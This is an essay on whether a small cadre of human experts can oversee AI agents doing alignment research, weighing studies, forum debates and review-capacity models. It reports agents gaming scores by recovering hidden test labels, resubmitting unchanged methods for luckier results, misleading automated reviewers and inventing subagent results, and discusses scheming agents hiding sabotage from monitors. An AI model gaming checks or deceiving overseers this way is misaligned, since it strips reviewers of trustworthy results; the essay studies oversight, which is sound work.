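# Can a small group of human experts oversee automated alignment research?

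## What the human reviewers would be overseeing

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes training methods that make a chatbot less likely to lie under pressure, tests of whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved, tools for examining a model's internal workings, and theory about how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. People did nearly all of this work until recently, but AI systems now do a growing share. A research agent is an AI model that developers connect to tools, such as a code editor and web search, and run in a loop so it can carry out a research task over hours or days. Alignment research is automated when such agents propose, run or write up a large part of the work.

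The idea of automating alignment research predates the agents that made it practical. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which has since collapsed, announced that it wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts. The team worried that human researchers would not keep up with AI systems that help to build their own successors. Someone still has to decide whether to believe the agents' results, and some plans give that task to a cadre, a small group of human experts whose judgement the whole plan relies on. Whether a cadre is enough depends on how many people it has, which tasks they must judge, and how many missed errors are acceptable.

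### Two studies of automated alignment researchers

Two studies from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and its fellowship programme give the clearest picture of what there would be to oversee. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision: train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong model for an AI system that has outgrown them. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

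$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the strong model only matches its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best worsened coding performance. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, the gain was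 half a point, which is within the noise.

The agents also gamed the measure. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and skipped the teacher. Others recovered hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, although Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries.

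In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from one problem to ten in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The ten include deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief), privacy violations and jailbreaks (being tricked into complying with a harmful request). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, so a method scored zero if any benchmark did not improve. Chen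 and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a smaller trial closer to real use, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten failures.

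For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in technical AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The paper acknowledges that this is an uneven comparison. The researchers could not run an idea, look at the score and try again, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The 28 also may not have been the strongest people in the field, who are the people a cadre would want.

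A comparison between two sets of agent runs is harder to dismiss. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. In the April study, loose human guidance had helped a good deal. Nine agents given different, deliberately vague starting points progressed faster than nine without them, which converged on the same few ideas. In August, giving each of five agents a different human idea made no difference. So the value of human advice on *methods* seems to depend on the problem, and neither study tested what happens when agents choose the problem.

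Chen and colleagues also searched the records of all 1,601 runs for cheating. An AI monitor flagged suspicious runs, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each of those in full, and the team excluded 39 runs, or 2.4% of the total. In 26, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden step (a few runs fit more than one category). The 2.4% includes only cheating that an AI monitor could find, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

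People did little of the research in either study, but they decided how to judge the results. They chose the failures to fix, selected and validated the benchmarks, set the rules on forbidden data, and kept one test out of the agents' reach. Afterwards they interpreted the scores, with some caution. Chen and colleagues warn that benchmarks are only proxies for behaviour in deployment, that the fixes may harm abilities nobody measured, and that the gains may not survive extensive further training on other tasks. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, similarly separates designing measures, which he classes as conceptual research, from running experiments. He thinks designing measures is often the hardest part of current empirical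 work.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Both studies used problems that come with a score, but much of alignment research has no such score. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides terms for this difference.

A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Fuzziness alone need not be a problem. People are good at judging whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is difficult to specify exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. Hard-to-supervise tasks are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much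 a good score on an honesty test reveals about how a far more capable system would act in the world, when nobody can safely release the system to find out.

A single task often has both crisp and fuzzy parts. An automated search for bad behaviour in a model looks crisp, but a person or an AI has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these small judgements affect larger ones, such as whether the experiment was valid.

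All of this work feeds into an overall safety assessment, the combined judgement, from all the evidence, of how likely the next AI system is to be dangerously misaligned. Bowkis and colleagues give a narrower, formal version, an estimate of

$$P(\text{next system is not scheming} \mid \text{evidence})$$

where a scheming system is one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. An early assessment might combine a large number of experiments in which the model behaved well with evidence about its internal representations. It could take the form of a formal safety case, a risk report or simply one person's judgement. Whatever the form, the estimate has to be calibrated: among many systems with an estimated 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should turn out to be a schemer.

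### Three jobs for people

"Human oversight" covers at least three jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's own use of agents, describes three: people choose the research goals, select which ideas and findings to follow up, and make the final decision on whether to scale up, halt or release a system.

Setting directions means choosing which problems the agents work on and what counts as success. This involves relatively few decisions, but a poor measure of success will misdirect every agent that optimises for it. Checking results means confirming that the code matches the write-up, that the score reflects a real change, and that the conclusion follows. The amount of checking grows with the agents' output. Making the final safety judgement means assembling the overall safety assessment and acting on it. This may happen only once for each new system,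 but it relies on everything accepted in the other two jobs, including any errors the reviewers missed.

The reviewers' job changes as automation advances. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage in which people set the targets and assemble the safety assessment themselves. Later, the agents invent the measures, propose the directions and increasingly draft the assessment, while people evaluate the agents' work, roughly as a funding body evaluates what its grant-holders submit. A group that could do the early job might not be able to do the later one.

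An exact form of the question is then: for each job, and for crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks separately, how many people of what ability would keep errors below a tolerable level? For checking results, a simple model makes the standard concrete. Suppose agents produce $R$ results, a share $e$ of which contain one serious error each. Reviewers closely examine a share $c$ of the results, picked at random. Their detection rate, the share of serious errors they find in the work they examine, is $d$. The expected number of errors left over is

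$$R \cdot e \cdot (1 - c\,d)$$

If 2% of 1,600 results, about the August total, were seriously wrong, and reviewers examined one in ten results and found half the errors in those, about 30 of the 32 errors would remain. These rates are purely illustrative. More reviewers would raise the share of results examined ($c$), better reviewers or tools would raise the share of errors found in them ($d$), and more reliable agents would lower the error rate ($e$).

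Thirty errors left after review may be tolerable in a set of candidate fixes for sycophancy, because most of those fixes won't be used. The final safety judgement is a single verdict, so the standard there should be the chance of calling a dangerous system safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such a mistake could survive extensive human checking.

### How much research AI does, and how many people work on safety

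The newest figures on automation are self-reported by the laboratories. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, gives estimates of how often agents finish a task unaided. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for inference and serving systems.

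OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). On who sets research directions, the same article reports that OpenAI's researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training (the later stages of a model's training) credited people with every idea they named for two recent models, while some colleagues in pre-training had begun to share the credit with an AI assistant. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished may also need substantial human correction.

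Anthropic used internal work records to rate its AI research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. At this level, Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at or above the level at which AI "collaborates" under close human direction, and none was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these a week reached a human.

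These numbers will probably date quickly. By November Anthropic had amended its S-1 (the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public) to warn that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, as quoted in thezvi's *AI #193*. But both companies' headline figures cover all AI research, and neither isolates the share of *alignment* research that agents do. The closest evidence is the share of computing power used for safety work, which in a sample week in July was about 6% of Anthropic's total for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, adds the company's caveat that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

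Transformer cites an estimate that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and puts the number at six times that, or about 600, by 2025. Such counts usually add up the estimated staff of organisations known for AI safety. They tend to miss academics and company researchers who do similar work under another name, and to include some employees who do something else, so 600 is only a rough figure. Anthropic's main internal platform alone was running about 50 agents for each of those 600 people, though most of the computing power behind AI-driven research there went to work other than safety. A cadre of reviewers would be a small fraction of the 600.

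## The case that a few experts are enough

A plan that relies on a small fraction of the field's 600 or so people depends on four premises. The first is that judging research is easier than producing it, so a few people can keep up with many agents. The second is that the safety conclusion depends on only a few of the agents' claims, so those people can leave most results unread. The third is that really good judges are rare and adding weaker ones makes the group's verdicts worse. The fourth is that AI can do the routine checking. Each premise has serious defenders, but hardly anyone has defended all four together, and someone who argues for one need not agree that a few experts are enough.

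### Why judging might be easier than producing

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has argued since 2022 that evaluating work is easier than producing it. In March of that year, on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, he proposed a "minimal viable product for alignment", an AI system just good enough at alignment research to help people work out the rest. In December, in a post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, he gave five reasons for optimism, including the relative ease of evaluation and the modesty of this goal. He argued that people don't have to solve every alignment problem and only need to align a system that can make more progress than they can.

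In the workshop talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) argued that it is often easier to evaluate something than to produce it. A spectator can tell who is winning a match without being able to play at that level, and a shopper can choose between smartphones without being able to build one. Computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Leike acknowledged exceptions, since it is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. He also wasn't sure that anyone has a good way of telling which economic policies are good. But he claimed that evaluation is easier than production in academic research, including alignment research.

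The case for a small group allows for imperfect judgement. If reviewers reject a sound result, the agents can produce another with some more computing time. The dangerous mistake is accepting an unsound result. A cautious group could reject a lot of good work and still be useful, as long as the work it accepted was nearly always right.

Leike's plan stayed much the same for a while. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview from that July, covers the Superalignment team's version, which had a four-year deadline. By January 2026 he had seen the results of much heavier reinforcement learning (training by reward). In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls that some early models trained this way cheated on coding tests, lied or deceived evaluators, but he thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he argues that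 developers can improve their safeguards step by step as they improve their models. This later argument seems to depend more on noticing failures in time to fix them than on recognising a finished solution.

### A buyer who does not understand the product

The best-known objection is John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), which compares people who would delegate alignment research to an AI with the client in a comedy sketch. The client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. She can't see that the request makes no sense, so she can't tell a good answer from a bad one. An unscrupulous expert will hand over something that looks right, and a well-meaning one will guess what she wants and may guess wrong. She will also struggle to find an honest, competent expert, because that takes some of the expertise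 she lacks.

In Wentworth's AI example, a developer asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has proposed. Colleagues with tools for examining the model's workings report that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with the outcome. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler, and thought trial and error could not fix them because people can't correct a failure they don't see. If he is right, Leike's step-by-step improvement only works on failures that somebody notices.

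The most popular reply under johnswentworth's post was that this argument proves too much. Jonathan Paulson pointed out that most white-collar jobs consist of thinking that someone else has delegated, and that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone on his own. Wentworth answered that delegation tends to work when the buyer could have done each piece personally, when the product is fairly standard, or when it only has to impress non-experts. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, thought that success depends on whether anyone can check the result. Nobody needed to understand rockets to see astronauts land on the Moon, and an ordinary clinical trial could show that a new kind of vaccine worked. Louis XV had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but the doctors of his time had no standard way to test whether a treatment worked.

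Wentworth accepted most of this, but he also described how his uncle paid for a custom app to track customers. The uncle could see that the app was slow and buggy, but he couldn't tell beforehand which developers were competent, and he couldn't afford to keep paying for whole apps until he found a competent one. In alignment research, a score on a test that the agents never saw is a bit like the Moon landing, while a safety assessment of an unreleased system is closer to the smallpox vaccine before clinical trials.

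Steven Byrnes pointed out a different problem with the objection. If people can't recognise a good idea when they see it, they can't solve alignment by themselves either, so the objection gives no reason to prefer human research to delegated research. Wentworth replied that people who want to delegate the problem have usually not tried very hard to understand it. Holden Karnofsky said this wasn't true of him, because he wanted researchers to work on alignment directly, partly so that they would be ready to automate it. He argued that if today's researchers would succeed given a lot more time, they would be reasonably likely to succeed given many AI systems of roughly human ability. But he allowed that future research might require skills that today's best people lack.

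In a later review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy complained that Wentworth had not fully engaged with the principle that checking work is easier than producing it. She noted that if the principle were mostly false, someone who solved alignment could not convince anybody. She thought delegation could achieve something if developers took one step at a time, thought at length about each proposal and had strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

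Wentworth's objection is partly an argument for choosing the group well. His remedy is for the buyers to become experts, and he thinks even partial expertise helps. But he means expertise in aligning systems much smarter than people, and he expected nobody to have much of it before such systems exist to test, so even the best people available might know fairly little about what they are buying.

### Trusting the process instead of reading every result

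Even if judging is easier than producing, a few people can't read everything that thousands of agents write. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, or by asking about the reputation of the professors who wrote it and how their peers reviewed it. Most judgements mix the two. A detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that the suspect could have invented it. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

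The distinction matters for a small group because evidence about a process covers every result it produces, rather than a single output. Carlsmith imagines checking an employee's code with a method that catches honest mistakes but not deliberate sabotage. The method is still good enough if there is separate evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything. Similarly, if experts could establish that a research agent was honestly trying to do good work, and that it did fuzzy tasks about as well as the crisp ones they can score, they could accept results that none of them had read. The safety conclusion would then rest on a handful of claims about the agent.

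Carlsmith suggests getting evidence for such claims from behaviour and from transparency. Suppose experts can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three. They can train an AI on level one and test it on level two, which gives them some behavioural evidence about level three. Transparency means using tools that reveal what a model is trying to do, or at least rule out some kinds of deception. He also describes a research process in which work continues without waiting for approval, while people evaluate it as it appears and step in only when they find a problem.

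People often have good evidence that their human colleagues are trying to do honest research. Carlsmith points out that this evidence may be harder to get for AI systems, so their outputs may need a more thorough reading than a colleague's. A scheming system could also behave well on exactly the levels that experts can grade, which would make the behavioural evidence useless. A wrong verdict on the process would do more damage than a careless reading of one paper, because it would affect every result at once.

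He is most optimistic about research in which experiments or formal proofs constrain the answer, as they do in biology and mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, people mostly rely on thinking about the question, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker. He proposes automating the experimental part first, then using it to test and improve the methods for evaluating the rest.

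Selective reading can also save a lot of work. Keep the error rate of 2% and the detection rate of one half from the earlier illustration, but suppose that only 20 of the 1,600 results carry the safety conclusion and that the reviewers examine all 20. The expected number of errors left among them is

$$20 \times 0.02 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.2$$

An expected 0.2 errors still means roughly an 18% chance that at least one essential result is wrong, if errors occur independently. The reviewers would also have to know which 20 results matter without closely examining the other 1,580.

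### Senior judgement as the scarce ingredient

Someone has to decide which results matter, and David Africa, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, expects AI to take over that kind of decision last. In a March note, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) sorts research into four categories. Work is easier to automate when the task is precisely specified and draws on few fields, the output is easy to check, feedback is fast, and training data is plentiful.

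| Category | Example from alignment research | Africa's expectation in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A: specified technical execution | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Nearly full automation of most tasks within 6 to 12 months |
| B: open-ended technical work within a field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Steady progress, probably slower in theory than in experiments |
| C: formalisation | Working out what a safety case about scheming would have to show | Perhaps a twofold gain from using AI as a sparring partner, and no step change within 18 months |
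| D: conceptual and strategic judgement | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Help at the margins, with full automation coming last |

Africa argues that as agents make research easier to carry out, choosing good directions becomes more valuable. One question can now lead to hundreds of experiments instead of one or two, and all of them may be wasted if the question is badly chosen. He advises funders to stop paying for the capacity to implement ideas and invest instead in senior researchers with good taste, along with the infrastructure that lets them direct more work. In his view, most of his own institute's research agendas are stuck on formalisation. Three of the five include explicit statements that the right crisp questions haven't been found.

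Africa's evidence is weakest on formalisation and strategic judgement, which matter most to the case for a cadre. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin, and his evidence on strategic judgement is mostly that nobody has claimed to automate it. He says he would change his mind if new ways of checking claims about alignment made formalisation much easier to automate, or if research taste turned out to be a product of good reasoning and search. According to Africa, Carlsmith thinks people could verify a safety case reasonably well through independent lines of evidence. If so, the experts would mainly weigh and assemble results from the more tractable categories, and rare strategic judgement would matter less.

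None of this favours a *small* group. Africa recommends, with low confidence, hiring a great many people with good taste. The case for a small group also depends on such people being rare and on weaker judges making the group's verdicts less accurate. In a simple majority vote, for example, three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time reach the right verdict about 97% of the time. Adding eight reviewers who are each right 60% of the time, with equal votes for everyone, lowers that to about 91%.

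However, the drop comes from the voting rule. If a single objection triggered a closer look, adding the eight reviewers could not reduce the number of errors caught, though it would produce more false alarms. Checking those alarms would take up the experts' time, which may be the more realistic way for weak reviewers to do harm.

### Two papers that experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents have the judgement that Africa thinks is scarce. In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

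One paper was about how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, processors for experiments and access to the open web. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments themselves. People patched one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite.

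The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped the most ambitious ones within about ten hours, and eventually wrote about negative results. Both agents used less than half of their model budget. The personas paper received a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The graders rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways.

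The agents also consulted AI reviewers. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, though its verdict was usually a "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' judgement. One external tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight. The AI reviews included many of the experts' criticisms, but they listed the most damaging ones, such as the hand-picked examples, among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have rethought the experiments. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers were recognising quality or just rejecting everything.

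These results fit Africa's view that execution is becoming easy while judgement isn't, but they aren't fully independent of that view, because Africa co-wrote the study and graded the personas paper. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The developers of both models have since released stronger ones.

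The study is very weak evidence about how *many* results a few experts could judge. Each grader had done the research personally, and even Wentworth expects a buyer to judge well in that situation. A cadre would mostly face questions that its members had not spent months on. Grading in such depth also took days of expert time, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Both papers were obviously poor, and the experts clearly rejected them. A competent, well-written paper with one serious error would be a harder test for a cadre, and the study can't show how often experts would accept one.

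### Leaving the routine checking to AI

If a thorough review takes days, a small group can oversee the research only when AI does most of the checking. Leike wants machines to take over the mental labour of evaluation so that people can focus on saying what they want. In his example, one model writes a large program and a second model looks for bugs, pointing to a line and giving an input that makes the program fail. Confirming the bug takes a person much less effort than finding it would have.

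He sorts tasks into levels on this basis. People can judge level-one tasks without help, and level-two tasks with an assistant that has learned only from level-one tasks. Alignment research that passed at level two would have no flaws that people could confirm once shown them, and Leike thinks reaching this level would already get the field very far. At higher levels, the assistants do work that people can't evaluate directly, so it becomes hard to know when to trust them. A system might also learn to recognise which tasks its overseers can't judge and cheat only on those.

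The shadow evaluations give a small example of AI doing useful routine checking. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the coordinating agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught the mistake each time. The AI reviewers were less useful for deciding which objections were fatal. If AI did the routine checking, the experts would be left to weigh the problems it found, which a few people might manage.

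A few experts would still depend on AI to select what they read. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents already works roughly like this, with about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaching a person. A few experts can easily read that many, but to check for problems the automated reviewers missed, they would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts those reviewers dismissed. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 dismissed transcripts contained a serious problem, they would need to read about 3,000 and find no serious problems, assuming they would recognise one.

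## The case that a few experts are too few

Someone has to draw that random sample, record the verdicts, follow up on problems and fill in when a reviewer is ill. People who think a small group of experts is too few tend to see oversight as work for an institution, with staff, fixed procedures and spare capacity. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues for building such capacity.

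According to the position paper, structural barriers limit automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. The paper opposes what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment research, which is that a shortage of capability is the main thing holding alignment research back, so the research will speed up as AI systems become more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

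### Fitting most of the work into 6 to 12 months

There is some logic to expecting a critical period. If AI systems will soon do more alignment research in a month than people have done in a decade, today's human research hardly matters, and people should concentrate on getting good work out of the later systems. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, accepts this reasoning but suggests that people who argue this way may lack ideas about what to do now. Much depends on whether AI adds to human research or multiplies it. If it adds, a small human contribution makes little difference to the total, but if it multiplies, doubling the number of able people beforehand could double what the critical period produces.

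The period might also be short for reasons outside alignment researchers' control. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that evaluation problems slow down AI capabilities research too, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve them. But he worries that the automation of science in general may come only after developers have lost much of the time they needed for alignment research.

A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows why more capable agents might not be enough. Suppose agents can speed up a share $p$ of a project by a factor $s$, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

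$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If agents do 80% of a 100-day project 20 times faster, that part falls from 80 days to 4. The other 20 days remain, so the whole project takes 24 days, which is only about four times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only five times faster. Those 20 days might include waiting for access to an unreleased model, finding a second team to repeat an experiment, or getting a decision from someone with the authority to stop a training run. A smarter research agent does little to shorten these steps unless people also let AI systems take them over.

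The size of the remaining share is an open question. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study about AI research in general, offers only modest support for the idea that judgement will be the constraint. Two participants said the bottleneck in generating research ideas was validation, meaning the ability to tell good ideas from bad ones, while limits on computing power came up in 11 interviews.

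### Procedures and spare capacity

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out procedures that such an institution could follow. Every major safety claim would automatically trigger an adversarial review, in which an independent group assumes the result is wrong and tries to prove it. Several teams would repeat the experiments, and reviewers new to the work would check critical conclusions line by line. In mainstream AI research, by contrast, a single team usually runs the experiments, peer review is light and polite, and harsh criticism earns the critic little. The proposal draws on high-reliability engineering and on Turner's theory that disasters incubate while errors build up unnoticed in an organisation.

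These analogies show why a small group of experts would struggle to carry out the procedures. If the same six people choose a research direction, check the results and then try to refute them, the work gets no outside review. The analogies don't show how many more errors the procedures would catch in alignment research.

Spare capacity matters because work arrives unevenly. Suppose results reach one reviewer at random times, and a review takes three working days on average but varies a lot. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before a review starts is

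$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times 3 \text{ days}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. At 80% the wait is 12 days. At 95% it is 57 days, which is nearly half the working days in six months. Five reviewers sharing one queue, each also busy 95% of the time, would cut the average wait to between 10 and 11 days while handling five times as much work.

This is a reason to want a larger group even if the extra members are no more accurate. But it applies only if the reviewers are interchangeable. If five people each cover a different speciality, there are five queues with one reviewer each.

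### How cheap research can misdirect reviewers

Under some conditions, making research easier to produce makes each hour of review less productive. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models this effect in academic peer review, which is already under strain. Achim cites Elsevier figures showing that its journals received more than 4.2 million submissions in 2025, up from 3.5 million the year before. In data from a major submission system, reviewers accepted 22% of invitations in 2024, down from 43% in 2018. The model holds the number of researchers fixed and makes it easier for each of them to produce an ambitious paper, without relying on growth in submissions.

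In the model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor doesn't. The editor sees only a paper's scope, roughly how ambitious it is, and uses that to decide how deeply reviewers will examine it. Researchers want deep review, because a result counts as established knowledge only after surviving it. Ambitious papers are costly to produce, which discourages weak researchers from imitating strong ones. They stay honest as long as

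$$\text{gain from the deeper review} \le \text{extra cost of the more ambitious paper}$$

Suppose imitation brings a weak researcher a benefit of 6 but takes extra effort equivalent to 8. The researcher is better off not imitating. If AI cuts the extra effort to 2, imitation becomes worthwhile.

The editor can respond by demanding even more ambitious papers from strong researchers, but that gives reviewers more to examine. Achim proves that keeping the gain from imitation at any fixed level eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. The alternative is to make imitation less rewarding by giving strong papers less scrutiny than they merit and weak papers more. Reviewers then spend too much time on work that is unlikely to yield much.

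Past some level of technology, making research easier to produce can no longer increase how much knowledge reviewers verify in a fixed amount of time, and may reduce it, even if the editor uses the best possible policy. The decline continues indefinitely in some versions of the model, but in others it eventually stops because the editor gives up trying to tell researchers apart.

Reviewers in the model are volunteers, and they give more time when an average hour of review contributes more to science. When that contribution falls, they review less, and the loss grows. If the marginal cost of reviewing rises in proportion to the hours supplied, their withdrawal multiplies the original loss by

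$$\frac{2}{2-\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which verified knowledge rises when reviewer time rises by 1%. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the loss is a third larger than it would have been if nobody had withdrawn.

Achim's result holds only if the editor can't see quality. When the editor can, easier production never reduces either verified knowledge or reviewer time. The theorem also can't be used to predict when the threshold will arrive. A finding Achim cites from Kusumegi and colleagues suggests that some of the usual signals of quality are already failing. Among manuscripts written with the help of language models, those with more sophisticated writing were less likely to be published, the reverse of the pattern among manuscripts people wrote alone.

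### The same model inside a laboratory

A laboratory pays its reviewers and tells them what to review, so it can prevent the withdrawal that Achim describes. Managers might still move reviewers to other projects, but they could reverse that decision. The misdirected scrutiny is harder to dismiss, because Achim derives it while holding reviewer time fixed.

A laboratory can also see much more than a journal editor. It has the agents' transcripts, can rerun their code, and can test their methods on data the agents never saw. For crisp tasks, this comes close to the case where quality is visible and there is no bottleneck. For fuzzy tasks, a transcript shows what an agent did but not whether its conclusion is good, so reviewers may still have to rely on how the work looks.

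The largest difference is in the producers' incentives. Achim's researchers seek scrutiny, whereas an agent that training has rewarded for accepted results would do better with a lenient reviewer. A scheming agent would do best if nobody read its sabotage at all. Such agents have no reason to imitate strong work to attract deeper review, and might instead make an important result look routine. Because producing work would take them little effort, they could also submit repeatedly until something passed, as some agents in the August study tried to do.

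Several of Achim's remedies suit a laboratory well. Automated checks of code and calculations reduce the time reviewers need for each result, and reliable screening before review lets the editor rely less on scope. Achim also considers submission fees that depend on a paper's scope. In an example with two types of researcher, these fees restore the allocation that an editor who could see quality would choose, once producing papers takes little enough effort. A laboratory could similarly charge reviewer time to each team's budget, though paying for reviewers' time doesn't guarantee careful reviews.

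These remedies need people to build the checks, set the charges and notice when agents have found a way around them, but they don't need many expert judges. So the model makes a clearer case for an institution to do this work than for a bigger panel of experts.

### Boeing's delegates and the 737 MAX

In aviation, a small group has overseen a large volume of technical work for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying new aircraft to employees of the manufacturers. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, these employees stay on their employer's payroll while acting on the FAA's behalf. In 2012, a joint report by government and industry recommended expanding the programme to help the FAA manage its workload.

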